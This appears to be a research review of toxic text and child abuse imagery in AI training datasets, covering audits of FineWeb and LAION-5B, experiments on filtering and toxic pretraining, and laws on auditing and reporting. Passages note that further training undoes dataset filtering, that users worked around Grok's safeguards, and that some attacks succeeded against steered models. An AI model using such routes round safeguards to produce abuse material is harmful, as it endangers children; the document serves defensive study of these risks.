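Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, argue that audits based on samples can miss rare clusters of toxic text. They built a search index of every document in the German, French, Italian and Swiss German parts of the Swiss AI project's filtered copy of FineWeb-2, a multilingual version of FineWeb. This came to about 1.5 terabytes. Indexing the German part took nearly eight hours on a supercomputer, after which most searches took a fraction of a second.

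The researchers tested the index with a dictionary of insults and slurs and reported the average number of matches per term. These numbers can't be converted into a rate of hate speech. For the three large languages, none of the averages exceeds 10,000, the point at which the search software stops counting by default, so the true numbers for common words are probably much higher. Someone also has to read the matches to tell whether they are hateful. A search for a rude German way of saying "shut up" returned a parody encyclopedia and a shop selling a mug with the phrase on it. A search of a related English corpus for the claim that vaccines cause autism returned several pages refuting it.

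A complete index of a corpus offers little advantage over a sample for estimating how common hate speech is. In a sample of 5.8 million pages, sampling error shifts a figure like Luccioni and Viviano's 5.24 per cent by only about 0.02 percentage points, while the choice of detector shifts it by several. An index is much more useful for finding particular documents. Someone who learns of a hateful website or a leaked private letter can check within seconds whether the corpus contains it, and the corpus's builders can then delete the material.

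### How corpus makers responded

Some developers decided not to filter toxic text. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open corpus of 3 trillion tokens, also reviews what was known about other models' training data. It concludes that Meta apparently did no toxicity filtering for Llama 2 and instead dealt with toxic output at a later stage of training. Meta did measure toxicity afterwards, by averaging the scores of each line in a document, whereas Elazar and colleagues counted a document as toxic if any single sentence was. A document with one extremely hateful line among 20 harmless ones would average near 0.05 under Meta's method but count as toxic under Elazar's. The Dolma team wrote that it knew "next to nothing" about the training data for Anthropic's Claude.

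The Dolma team used early results from Elazar and colleagues while building its corpus, which helped it find noisy text and a fault in its deduplication software. This was possible because the two groups worked at the same institute and the audit was finished before the corpus.

The Swiss AI project replaced word lists with classifiers. *Apertus* (2025), the report on its open language model, describes a separate toxicity classifier for each language the team filtered. The team trained the classifiers on examples of bias based on race, gender, religion or disability, and of violence and abuse. It then removed the highest-scoring 5 per cent of documents in each language.

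The weakness of a fixed quota is that languages differ in how much toxic text they have. If 3.9 per cent of documents are toxic, as Mendu and colleagues estimate for FineWeb, even a perfect classifier has to remove some harmless ones to fill the quota. In a language where 10 per cent of the text is pornography, as in parts of CCAligned, at least half of the pornography would remain. However, a quota ranks documents within each language, so it doesn't need a common threshold. This helps because a classifier's score of 0.5 may not mean the same thing in German as in Italian.

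*Safety Pretraining* (2025) proposes that builders publish a "Data Safety Report Card" with each corpus, showing the distribution of safety scores in a sample of the data and the number of harmful phrases per million tokens. The phrase rate compares corpora with short and long documents more fairly than a percentage of documents does. But it again depends on a list of phrases, and a corpus can contain very few phrases from such a list and still have many documents flagged by a classifier, as C4 does with one document in 17.

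*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a survey from May 2026, describes lists of toxic keywords and banned domains as a popular way to filter training text. Dodge and colleagues had advised against blocklists five years earlier. For the contents of C4 and mC4, the survey still relies largely on the audits that Dodge, Kreutzer, Elazar and their colleagues published between 2021 and 2023.

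## What the material does to models trained on it

An audit can show that a dataset contains abuse images or hate speech, but not that a model learned anything from them or that removing them would have made the model safer. The Stanford audit found abuse images in LAION-5B, and the Stanford Internet Observatory described image generators as "trained directly on CSAM", but a few thousand pictures among billions may have had little effect. If a generator could have learned to produce abuse images from lawful pictures alone, deleting the abuse images from its training data would not have prevented this.

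### Two explanations for what Stable Diffusion could produce

Early versions of Stable Diffusion could produce CSAM. One explanation is that they were trained on abuse images and learned to generate similar ones. The other is that image generators can combine concepts that appear only separately in their training data. A model trained on pictures of astronauts and pictures of horses can draw an astronaut on a horse. Similarly, a model trained on adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children may be able to produce CSAM even if its training data contained none.

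The early versions were trained on all of these. Thiel told Hendrix that their developers used a broad cross-section of LAION-5B, including the pictures with high unsafe scores. Thorn calls Stable Diffusion 1.5 a "uniquely high risk" for both reasons in *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*.

The lawful pictures far outnumbered the suspected abuse images. LAION's software rated about 67 million images in the English part of LAION-5B as explicit, roughly 20,000 for each of the 3,226 suspected abuse entries in the whole dataset. A model could therefore plausibly have gained the ability to generate abuse images just by combining what it learned from lawful ones. But an abuse image shows a model that combination directly, so it may have much more influence than one additional lawful picture.

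According to 404 Media, Thiel's report says that the amount of CSAM in the data doesn't necessarily mean that it "drastically influences" what a model can produce beyond the model's ability to combine concepts, but that "it likely does still exert influence". This is a judgement, since the audit searched a dataset and didn't compare models. Researchers can't lawfully run the direct test, which would be to train the same generator with and without abuse images and see what each could produce.

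Thiel was more certain about the effect of pornography. He told Hendrix that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 are so biased towards sexualising women that users sometimes can't get a picture of a clothed woman even when they ask for one. However, the makers of many of these models had trained them further on explicit pictures, so LAION-5B may not be the main cause.

### Repeated pictures and memorisation

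A generator can also memorise a training picture and produce a near copy of it. This is more likely for pictures repeated in the dataset, such as the abuse images that the Stanford team found up to eight times, but nobody can tell from the dataset alone whether any model memorised them.

Filtering works better against memorisation than against combination, because a model can't memorise a picture it has never trained on. Removing duplicate pictures also helps, and developers of language models do the same with text. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes removing duplicate and near-duplicate passages before training to reduce the risk of memorisation.

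### Filtering children out of the training data

If generators can produce CSAM by combining what they learn from lawful images of children and of adult sexual content, removing only the abuse images isn't enough. Developers would also have to remove one of those two kinds of lawful image. Thorn and other organisations recommend removing pictures of children from any dataset that contains adult sexual content, and companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this filtering works.

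The researchers first compared more than 20 automatic methods of detecting children, using captions, images or both. One test set was a sample of 10,000 pictures of people from CC3M, a collection of captioned web images. Human reviewers had found children in 1,675 of them. The best method detected 93.9 per cent of these but also wrongly flagged 35 per cent of the pictures without a child. On a second test set, drawn from LAION's data, the best method detected 92.4 per cent of the pictures with children.

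About 7 per cent of the pictures in CC3M show a child. If the same is true of LAION-2B-en, it contains around 160 million such pictures, and a method that detects 93.9 per cent of them would miss about 10 million. Checking the whole dataset one picture at a time would take between 10 and 476 years, depending on the method, though many computers could share the work.

The researchers then trained image generators from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two datasets, one of 2.3 million pictures and one of 34 million. They couldn't lawfully test whether the models produced CSAM, so they tested for a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses. Like CSAM, it combines a child with something that a model can learn from pictures of adults. Human raters judged whether each generated picture showed a child wearing glasses and how old the child looked.

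Filtering made these pictures only slightly harder to produce. Koltermann (2026), in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, reports that filtering added up to about ten attempts. The children in the pictures also looked at least six years older on average. But people who can download a model can train it further, which undid most of this protection.

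Further training can teach a model to produce what even a perfect filter kept out of its original training data. To simulate such a filter, the researchers used a cartoon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion was trained. The original model never produced the character, but a version with further training did. The researchers conclude that filtering children out of training data gives limited protection for models that a company keeps on its own servers, and none for models that anyone can download.

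The filter also had drawbacks. It removed about 27 per cent of the pictures in CC3M, and roughly three-quarters of those didn't show a child. Women in pictures of "mothers" looked older after filtering. Models trained on the larger dataset also became worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most of its playground pictures included children.

Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that a child wearing glasses is a much simpler subject than CSAM, so the extra effort for real abuse images could be larger or smaller. Their models were also small, and they argue that filtering would protect less at full scale because more pictures of children would remain in a larger dataset after filtering.

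The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 left pictures with high scores for unsafe content out of its training data, but other researchers found that the model could still produce explicit images. Another team removed all pictures of people from its training data. The resulting model may be safe, but it could not draw people, so few users would want it.

There is still a good case for filtering. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block requests, check the output and ban users, and if filtering forces people to make more attempts, the company has more chances to notice misuse. Creţu and colleagues tested filtering alone and recommend studying it in combination with other defences. Their results also give little reason not to remove known CSAM, which would take out only one entry in 1.8 million from LAION-5B, while their filter removed more than a quarter of the data.

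### Who gets the label "criminal"

Researchers can test models directly for the effects of hateful content. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane and colleagues compared 14 open versions of CLIP, some trained on LAION-400M and others on LAION-2B-en. They tested the models on photographs of 597 people who had agreed to take part and had stated their own race and gender. All had neutral expressions and wore the same grey T-shirt.

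Each model had to match each photograph with one of eight labels: "human being", four labels for animals, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". All except "human being" came from OpenAI's own test of CLIP. The model computes the cosine similarity c between the photograph and a sentence such as "A photo of a criminal", then turns the eight similarities into probabilities:

probability of label j = exp(100 × c_j) / [exp(100 × c_1) + … + exp(100 × c_8)]

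Multiplying the similarities by 100 turns small differences between them into large differences in probability. If a photograph has a similarity of 0.25 to "criminal" and 0.22 to "human being", the first label gets about 20 (e³) times the probability of the second.

| Share labelled "criminal" | Large model, LAION-400M | Large model, LAION-2B-en | Small model, LAION-400M | Small model, LAION-2B-en |
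|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 12.4% | 77.4% | 99.5% | 79.6% |
| Latino men | 1.9% | 71.2% | 98.1% | 51.0% |
| White men | 8.1% | 61.3% | 89.3% | 33.3% |
| Asian men | 0% | 28.9% | 88.9% | 9.6% |

The paper's summary reports a 65 per cent rise for Black men in the large model, meaning 65 percentage points. The rate increased more than sixfold. In the small model it fell by 20 points. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) announced that larger datasets make models more likely to classify people of colour as criminals, without mentioning the fall in the small model.

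For Black and Latino men, training the large model on the larger dataset mostly replaced one insulting label with another. In the paper's breakdown of all eight labels, "criminal" rose by 63 points for Black men while "suspicious person" fell by 65. For Latino men, "criminal" rose by 69 points and "suspicious person" fell by 75. "Human being" hardly changed for either group. That label fell most for White women, by 56 points.

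The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of hateful captions, or even of dataset size. The two datasets differ in other ways, the models may have had different training settings, and only one large model design was available in both versions. Birhane and colleagues warn that changing the labels or the wording of the sentences could easily reverse the results. They argue that they still got very biased results with standard settings and an easy set of photographs. The table supports the claim of bias, since Black men had the highest rate among the men in every column.

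Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) looked for a more direct link between data and models in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. They used software to label the apparent gender and race of about 200 million people across the whole dataset, then searched for captions containing any of 63 crime-related words. Relative to their share of the dataset, men appeared with these captions 57 per cent more often, people who looked Black 51 per cent more, and people who looked Middle Eastern 206 per cent more. People who looked White appeared with them 22 per cent less often.

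To test whether models pick up such patterns, the team measured how often pictures captioned with each of more than 2,000 words for jobs and social roles showed women, and how strongly CLIP associated each word with women. The correlation between the two measures was 0.75 to 0.84, depending on which pictures they used to test CLIP. A linear fit based on the captioned pictures therefore predicts about 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's bias. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, the figure was about 64%.

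This is good evidence that CLIP learned its gender associations from the dataset, since the models had trained on the same pictures and captions. The evidence is weaker for Stable Diffusion, which trained on parts of LAION-5B, not on LAION-400M. For race, the results were inconclusive because too few captions paired the chosen words with people who weren't White. The crime captions and the "criminal" labels are consistent with each other, but nobody has shown that one caused the other.

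### Training language models on toxic text

Researchers can run better-controlled experiments with text because they can lawfully train the same model with and without toxic material. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, using small language models with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns). They used a fixed amount of C4 as clean text and varied how many posts they added from an anonymous message board notorious for hateful content. The posts made up between 0 and 25 per cent of the training data.

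As expected, the models trained on more of these posts produced more toxic text, at least up to a share of 20 per cent. The team then applied several methods to make the finished models less toxic. Steering shifts a model's internal activity away from toxicity as it generates text. Fine-tuning trains it further on good answers, and preference training trains it to favour better answers. The table gives average toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one of the two tests.

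| Method applied after training | No added posts | 10 per cent added posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model that had trained on the hateful posts started out worse but ended up better with every method. With steering, a 10 per cent share of hateful posts worked best, and larger shares gave worse results.

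Li and colleagues think the reason is how models store concepts. A model represents a concept roughly as a direction in a space of many dimensions. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. The team measures the overlap, or entanglement, of concept i as

E_i = the largest value of |v_i · v_j| for any other concept j

where each v is a direction of length 1. The value is 0 if a direction is at right angles to all the others, and 0.5 if the nearest one is 60 degrees away. In a toy model with 12 patterns and only four dimensions, the rarest patterns overlapped most with others, and the overlap fell as the team added examples of them. If toxicity is rare in the training data, its direction may overlap with those of harmless concepts, so suppressing it also damages other abilities.

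Strong steering does cause such damage. It raised perplexity on ordinary web text from about 14 to 25 for the model with added posts, and from about 13 to 18 for the clean model. Weak steering gives a fairer comparison. The weakly steered model with added posts was less toxic than the strongly steered clean model, and its perplexity was only about 14. The evidence on deliberate attacks is less convincing. With strong steering, 38.5 per cent of 200 attacks succeeded against the model with added posts and 46 per cent against the clean one, a difference that could be due to chance.

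*Safety Pretraining* seems at first to recommend the opposite. It scored web text for safety and used the scores to build models of 1.7 billion parameters that were intended to be safe from the start. It then gave all the models safety training, followed by ordinary training on maths problems, and measured how often they complied with harmful requests. The maths training matters because further training, even on harmless material, can weaken what a model learned in safety training.

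A model trained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8 per cent of the requests. A model trained only on the safest text did worse, at 43.8 per cent. The rate fell to 33.6 per cent when the team added unsafe passages that another model had rewritten to explain why they were harmful. Adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests lowered it to 25.1 per cent, and adding educational texts about ethics lowered it to 20 per cent. When the team also marked unsafe passages with a warning tag and steered the model away from text likely to carry the tag, the rate was about 8 per cent.

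Both papers found that filtering alone is a poor way to make the finished model safe, and that a model benefits from seeing harmful text in a form that lets it tell harmful from harmless. They also agree that the data shapes what a model does before any safety training. At that stage, the *Safety Pretraining* model complied with 11 per cent of harmful requests, against 44 per cent for the ordinary one. The two papers' percentages can't be compared, however, because they measure different behaviours, and a model that refuses a dangerous request can still continue a racist sentence.

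The two teams differ on how much to rely on corrections made after the main training. Li and colleagues leave the toxic text as it is and suppress its effects later. The other team argues that later corrections are too fragile to rely on for this. If somebody removes the steering from Li's model, its toxicity score returns to 49.5, worse than the clean model's 41.4. A company can prevent that removal by keeping the model on its own servers, but not if it releases the model for download.

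The "clean" model in Li's experiment was trained on C4, which also contains some toxic text. Mendu and colleagues estimated that 2.1 per cent of C4's pages were harmful, counting five kinds of harm. So the experiment compares a little toxic text with a lot of it, and doesn't show what would happen with none. Both teams used models far smaller than current commercial ones, and Li and colleagues say that developers would have to experiment to find the best amount of toxic text for their own models.

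*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found a similar pattern with text about AI systems. Adding invented documents about AI systems behaving well improved the model's behaviour more than just filtering out discussions of them behaving badly. In many of the added documents, an AI system considers a harmful action and decides against it, so the model still reads about the harm.

The same paper cites earlier work in which filtering did make models ignorant of particular technical topics. This fits the image results. Filtering seems to work when a model can't reconstruct the missing material from the remaining data, as with specialised technical knowledge, and to work badly when it can. Developers still use filters; the *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, lists the removal of sexual content and sensitive personal data among its safety measures.

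### Harm to the people in the pictures

Copying abuse images harms the children in them, whatever a model learns from the images, so the results for toxic text are no reason to keep abuse images in a dataset. The NudeNet dataset, for example, spread such images among researchers, even though the detectors trained on it produce no images. Thorn points out that children cannot consent to the abuse or to the record of it.

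Generated images do further harm, and cleaning the training data can't prevent all of it. The IWF (2026) says its analysts can often tell an image is AI-generated only because they recognise the victim and know that the event never happened. Offenders can adapt a model to a particular child, so the child's picture doesn't need to be in the original dataset. Thiel told Hendrix in December 2023 that he knew of at least five recent cases of people using models apparently derived from Stable Diffusion to make explicit pictures of schoolchildren.

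Ordinary photographs raise a similar question of consent. According to PBS, the Stanford report questions whether AI developers should train on any photographs of children, even harmless ones. Creţu's results suggest that removing them would make a generator only somewhat safer, but parents can reasonably object to the use of a birthday photo even if it doesn't affect the model's output.

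## What the law allows auditors and requires of dataset holders

An auditor who opens a suspicious picture to see whether it shows abuse may commit the same crime as someone who collects such pictures. *Position* (2026), a paper by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn, lists what different groups may do:

| | General public | AI developers | Reporting hotlines | Police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
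| View or hold CSAM | No | Only in rare cases | Yes | Yes |
| Use hash lists | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train a model on CSAM | No | Only in rare cases | Yes | Yes |
| Generate CSAM | No | No | No | Yes |

The row on hash lists matters most for dataset audits. A private person who suspects that a dataset contains child abuse material cannot look at the pictures or get the hash lists that would let them check without looking. They can only report the suspicion to an organisation such as C3P.

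Keeping a list of suspicious links may also be legally risky. *Semi-Supervised Classification of Social Media Posts* (2021), a study of online advertising by the sex industry, warns researchers that storing the web addresses of abuse images could make them liable. It advises anyone who finds such images to report them to NCMEC and delete them. This is one research team's cautious reading of the law, not a court ruling, but a university's lawyers might well agree.

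### The developer who lost his Google account

Mark Russo, an independent developer, was building an app that detects nude images on the user's device. To test it, he downloaded NudeNet, the dataset in which C3P later found abuse images, and unpacked it in his Google Drive. On 31 July 2025, he lost access to his Google account and every service connected to it. According to 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*, Google told him the account held content involving "a child being sexually abused or exploited".

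Russo reported the dataset to C3P, and his report eventually led to its removal. He still couldn't get into his accounts for months, and he called the effect of the ban "devastating".

Google says it uses both automated technology and specialist staff to identify CSAM in accounts. Its software had no obvious way to tell a developer testing a nudity filter from someone who collects abuse images, since both would have the same files. A person who read Russo's explanation could have told the difference, and human review seems to have failed here. The suspension was Google's decision about its own service, and no court had found that Russo did anything wrong.

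The case also gives other people a reason not to report what they find. Someone who unpacked NudeNet on a home hard drive would have had the same images without Google noticing, and reporting the dataset would have meant admitting to having a copy.

### Knowing possession in the United States

*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2024), a guide by the law firm Orrick, explains that US federal law punishes *knowing* possession of such material. A research group that downloaded the images in LAION-5B in 2022 without knowing that any showed abuse therefore probably committed no crime.

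That group's position is less clear after the Stanford audit came out in December 2023. If the group is told that a particular file is an abuse image and keeps it, it knowingly possesses that image. But most readers of the audit learned only that the dataset contained such images somewhere. A prosecutor could argue that this is enough to show knowledge, and the group could answer that it couldn't have identified a single illegal file among billions. American courts also treat a person who deliberately avoids learning the truth as knowing it, so refusing to check isn't a reliable defence.

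Federal law gives people who find child abuse images by accident a defence if they had fewer than three and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. This can help someone who finds one image in a small sample, but it would not help a group that discovers it has a full copy of NudeNet, which held far more than two.

Auditors of newer crawls also have to deal with a growing number of AI-generated pictures. Orrick notes that the federal ban covers generated images "indistinguishable" from a real child, even if the child doesn't exist. Auditors therefore can't assume that a picture is legal to keep just because it looks artificial.

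The ban probably doesn't cover trained models. Gupta (2024), in *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM*, points out that the federal definition requires a "visual depiction", and a model's weights are numbers. On that reading, a company that had to delete its copy of LAION-5B could lawfully keep a model trained on it, even if the model had memorised some of the abuse images. Gupta wants Congress to extend the definition to models trained mainly to produce CSAM. That still wouldn't cover a general image generator whose training data happened to include CSAM.

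### The duty to report

Internet companies must report suspected child sexual exploitation to NCMEC. Traverse Legal stresses in *Does My AI Company Have to Report Illegal Content?* that this duty depends on what a company knows, and federal law does not require companies to search for it. The law was written for businesses that provide online services to the public, so it probably does not cover a university group that keeps a dataset for its own research.

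A company that finds abuse images in its training data has to report them and can no longer say that it didn't know, while a company that never searches has nothing to report. This gives companies with huge datasets a reason not to search them. Amazon and the other companies that scan their training data do so by choice.

The law has also required little detail in reports. In a March 2026 report, NCMEC complained that many companies leave out "sufficient or actionable information" because nothing requires them to include it, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). The extreme case for training data is Amazon's million reports, which included no web addresses. Reports about users can have just as little detail. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, cites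 Oregon's claim that investigators could at first use fewer than 13,500 of more than 135,000 reports from Elon Musk's company xAI.

Congress fixed one weakness in May 2024 with the REPORT Act, which requires companies to preserve the material behind a report for a full year. Riana Pfefferkorn and her colleagues at Stanford had found the earlier period too short for the police (Mithani, 2025, *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*).

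Gupta proposes a much harsher remedy for the incentive not to look. Anyone who released an unvetted web-scale dataset would be strictly liable, meaning responsible for illegal content in it whether or not they knew about it. But the rule would apply only to released datasets, so a company could escape it by keeping its data private. A group like LAION, which releases its datasets, would face the full risk, and the likely result is fewer open datasets for outsiders to audit.

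### The PROACTIV AI Data bill

On 22 July 2025, Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced a bill that relies on encouragement instead. U.S. Congress' *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025) would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for technical standards, one year to publish a framework for detecting, removing and reporting child abuse images in training data. The agency would have to take public comments and work with other organizations it considers appropriate, including NCMEC and the Department of Justice. The National Science Foundation would support research into new detection methods.

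The framework would be voluntary. Developers and dataset builders who followed it would be protected from lawsuits over how they detected, removed or reported the images. They would lose that protection if they acted with malice, recklessness or gross negligence, or if they took part in producing abuse images. The existing duty to report to NCMEC would not change.

The bill leaves large gaps in protection for auditors. It bars any "cause of action", the usual term for a civil claim, but doesn't change the criminal law on possession. A developer who fully followed the framework would be safe from a lawsuit, but would still depend on prosecutors to see the search as lawful. The Department of Justice would presumably be reluctant to prosecute someone for following guidance it had helped to write, but the bill wouldn't prevent it from doing so.

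The protection is also limited to AI developers and "data collectors", meaning people who specialise in gathering, cleaning or labelling training data. It would probably cover LAION but not David Thiel, who searched a dataset that somebody else had built. The bill applies only to datasets made with crawlers or scraping tools, such as LAION-5B, so it may not cover a collection that a social network takes from its own users' posts.

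Office of Senator John Cornyn (2025) describes the aim as removing *known* abuse material, although the bill's text has no such limit. The difference would matter because hash matching alone could satisfy a framework limited to known material.

The bill has made no visible progress. LegiList's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* lists its latest action as referral to the Senate's commerce committee, on the day the senators introduced it. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which follows a selection of AI bills, listed only one as enacted by 3 August 2026. That was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with people who publish intimate images without consent and the platforms that host them. If PROACTIV doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in the first days of January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

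### Permission to test models

Much of the American debate about protecting researchers concerns the related problem of testing whether an image generator can produce CSAM. The tester would have to try to generate it, and succeeding would be a crime. Mithani reports that no federal law protects companies or researchers who run such tests. Arkansas law has an exception, but it does not protect against federal charges.

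The law affects even specialists. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that when one of its models performs badly, his team has to wait for feedback from partners who are legally allowed to hold the images. He said Thorn would do more testing itself if it were clearer which parts of the work were legally risky.

Pfefferkorn wants Congress to create a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from prosecution if they meet set conditions. She compares the situation to computer security, where researchers who looked for flaws in other people's systems risked prosecution as hackers until 2022. That year, the Department of Justice announced that it would not charge those who did so in good faith. The department could write a letter making a similar promise about CSAM testing, but a later administration could withdraw it.

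The main worry about a safe harbour is that offenders could pretend to be testers. Pfefferkorn suggests protecting only people whom a company employs or contracts. That would exclude most impostors, but if Congress applied the same condition to datasets, it would also exclude independent auditors such as the Stanford team, which did not need LAION's permission to search LAION-5B. A company that wanted to hide problems in its dataset would be unlikely to contract its critics to audit it.

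### Britain's authorised testers

The British government went further in November 2025, when it proposed a "technology testing defence" as an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) describes the change. The bill already let ministers authorise tests of image generators made for child abuse. The amendment replaced this with a wider power to make regulations that give authorised people a defence against the relevant criminal offences when they test AI models for CSAM, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images.

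The UK government argued that without testing, developers can't tell when their safeguards fail. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that technology companies and child-safety charities could be authorised to examine AI tools before release. Including charities answers part of the objection to Pfefferkorn's narrower version, since a charity can be independent of the company whose model it tests.

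The bill became law on 29 April 2026. According to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DWF, only some of the Act's provisions came into force on 29 June. The testing defence also depends on further regulations, and it protects nobody until ministers have made them and authorised somebody.

The government has described the defence as a way to test what models can produce, and has not mentioned searching training data in its published explanations. The defence therefore may not protect an auditor who checks a copy of an image dataset held in Britain. Regulations could perhaps let an authorised tester examine a model's training data as part of a test, but this would not cover a dataset like NudeNet, which people download separately from any model.

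Such an auditor would have to rely on older law. Under the Criminal Justice Act 1988, a person charged in England and Wales with possessing an indecent photograph of a child has a defence if they prove they had a legitimate reason for having it. A second defence is to prove that they had not seen the photograph and neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. Research can be a legitimate reason, but a court would decide that only after the researcher had been charged. The second defence would protect someone who innocently downloaded LAION-5B in 2022. It is much weaker for someone who kept the copy after reading about the Stanford audit, because they then had cause to suspect.

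The Act also creates an offence covering AI models "optimised to create CSAM", according to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (May 2026). Someone who fine-tunes a generator on abuse images would be an obvious target. Stable Diffusion 1.5 would probably fall outside the offence, since its developers built it for general use and included abuse images in its training data by accident.

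### Erasure and disclosure in the European Union

Criminal law in the European Union is mostly national, but a 2011 directive sets minimum rules on child abuse offences. It requires member states to punish possession of child abuse material when it is intentional and "without right". According to the directive's preamble, the phrase "without right" allows a country to provide a defence for scientific or similar purposes. No country has to do so, so an audit that is lawful in one country may be a crime in another.

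*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) notes that Germany, where LAION is based, punishes the production, possession and distribution of child sexual abuse material. Its criminal code exempts people who handle the material solely to carry out official or professional duties. A hotline analyst can rely on this exemption much more safely than a nonprofit volunteer who decides to check a dataset.

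The European Commission proposed revising the 2011 directive in February 2024, partly to cover realistic AI-generated images. The European Parliament adopted its position in June 2025 and asked for a ban on AI systems made for child abuse. Governments usually have about two years to pass the national laws that put a directive into effect, so national laws based on the 2011 directive still apply to auditors in late 2026.

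Data protection law applies to far more of the pictures in a dataset than criminal law does. Article 17 of the GDPR, which LAION cited when it withdrew LAION-5B, lets people demand that an organisation erase their personal data, and requires the organisation to erase data it has processed unlawfully. Any recognisable picture of a child is personal data, including an ordinary family photograph, so the article can help the families whose photographs Human Rights Watch found, even though criminal law does not help them.

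The article includes an exception for research that erasure would make impossible or seriously impair. LAION could hardly have used it for the abuse images, since removing so few entries would not impair anyone's research. In practice, an organisation also has to find a picture before it can erase it. The article partly addresses the problem of old copies by requiring an organisation that must erase data it has published to take reasonable steps to tell others who hold the data that the person wants it erased. LAION's public call to delete old copies was a step of this kind.

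A company that operates in both Europe and the United States has to reconcile this with American law, which requires it to preserve the material it reports to NCMEC for a year. It can comply with both by immediately removing the images from its training data and storing the reported copies securely elsewhere.

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires a company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training. The Commission's July 2025 template for the summary covers the names of large public datasets, the main web domains the company scraped, and a general description of how it removed illegal content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Companies with older models have until August 2027 to comply.

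Outsiders could learn from a summary like this that a model had trained on LAION-5B, and they could then consult the Stanford audit. For example, a summary would have given this information to the model-sharing site that said it didn't know what data Stable Diffusion 1.5 had trained on. But a company can truthfully write that it filtered for illegal content without saying how much it found or how much its filter missed. LAION could have written the same about its 2021 filter. The duty also applies to companies that offer models, so a group that publishes only a dataset doesn't have to write a summary.

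### The lawsuit over Grok's training data

On 26 August 2026, a survivor of child abuse sued xAI in a federal court in San Jose under the name Jane Doe 1. She alleges that the company trained its Grok model on images of her abuse and then on pictures that Grok had generated, according to the Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* (2026). Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026) calls it apparently the first publicly reported lawsuit to claim that xAI trained Grok on child sexual abuse material.

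A child abuse victim is suing xAI under Masha's Law, which lets victims of federal child pornography offences recover at least $150,000 per violation (AFP, *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images*, 2026). She wants to represent thousands of other victims. If there were 2,000 of them with one violation each, the minimum would be $300 million. She has also asked the court to order xAI to destroy any illegal material it holds.

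These are allegations, and press accounts of the complaint contain no direct evidence of what was in xAI's training data. One argument rests on Grok's output. The plaintiff says that C3P identified AI-generated abuse images of her, and that Grok produced new images of her from the old ones. But Grok can alter a picture that a user uploads without having trained on images of the person in it. CyberScoop also reports a claim that the "well known hash-values" of her images have turned up in Grok deepfakes. A newly generated picture would not normally share a hash with an old photograph, so a match would be better explained by somebody having posted or lightly edited the original.

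The plaintiff also argues that Grok probably trained on any abuse images posted publicly on Musk's social network X, because xAI's terms of service treat public posts there as training material. This is plausible, since audits have found such images on other large platforms, but it assumes that xAI didn't remove them before training. The plaintiffs in an earlier case alleged that xAI, unlike Google and OpenAI, doesn't use standard methods to filter abuse content out of its training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*.

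xAI did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment on the August lawsuit, and SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, did not immediately respond to AFP. The company has since defended itself against other accusations. On 23 November, Oregon and Virginia sued over abuse images that Grok had allegedly generated. In a statement quoted by Silverman, the company replied that sexual content involving minors "has no place on X or in Grok". It blamed users who had worked to get around its safeguards, and said that its classifiers screen every prompt and check every output. All of this concerns what Grok produces, so it leaves the allegation about training unanswered.

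The court could settle whether xAI held the plaintiff's images, which no outside auditor can do. If the case gets far enough and xAI still has its training data, her lawyers can ask for an order that lets experts compare the data with hashes of her images. A match would prove that the company had held the images. She would probably still have to show that it did so knowingly, because Masha's Law depends on federal offences, and the possession offence requires knowledge.

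A separate class action involves a public dataset. Three teenagers from Tennessee, who had already sued xAI, added Stability AI to their case in July 2026. Their lawyers at Lieff Cabraser allege that Stability AI trained early versions of its models on a dataset "known to contain CSAM". The company told Michigan Public that any suggestion that safety isn't a top priority is "categorically wrong", and that it has robust safeguards.

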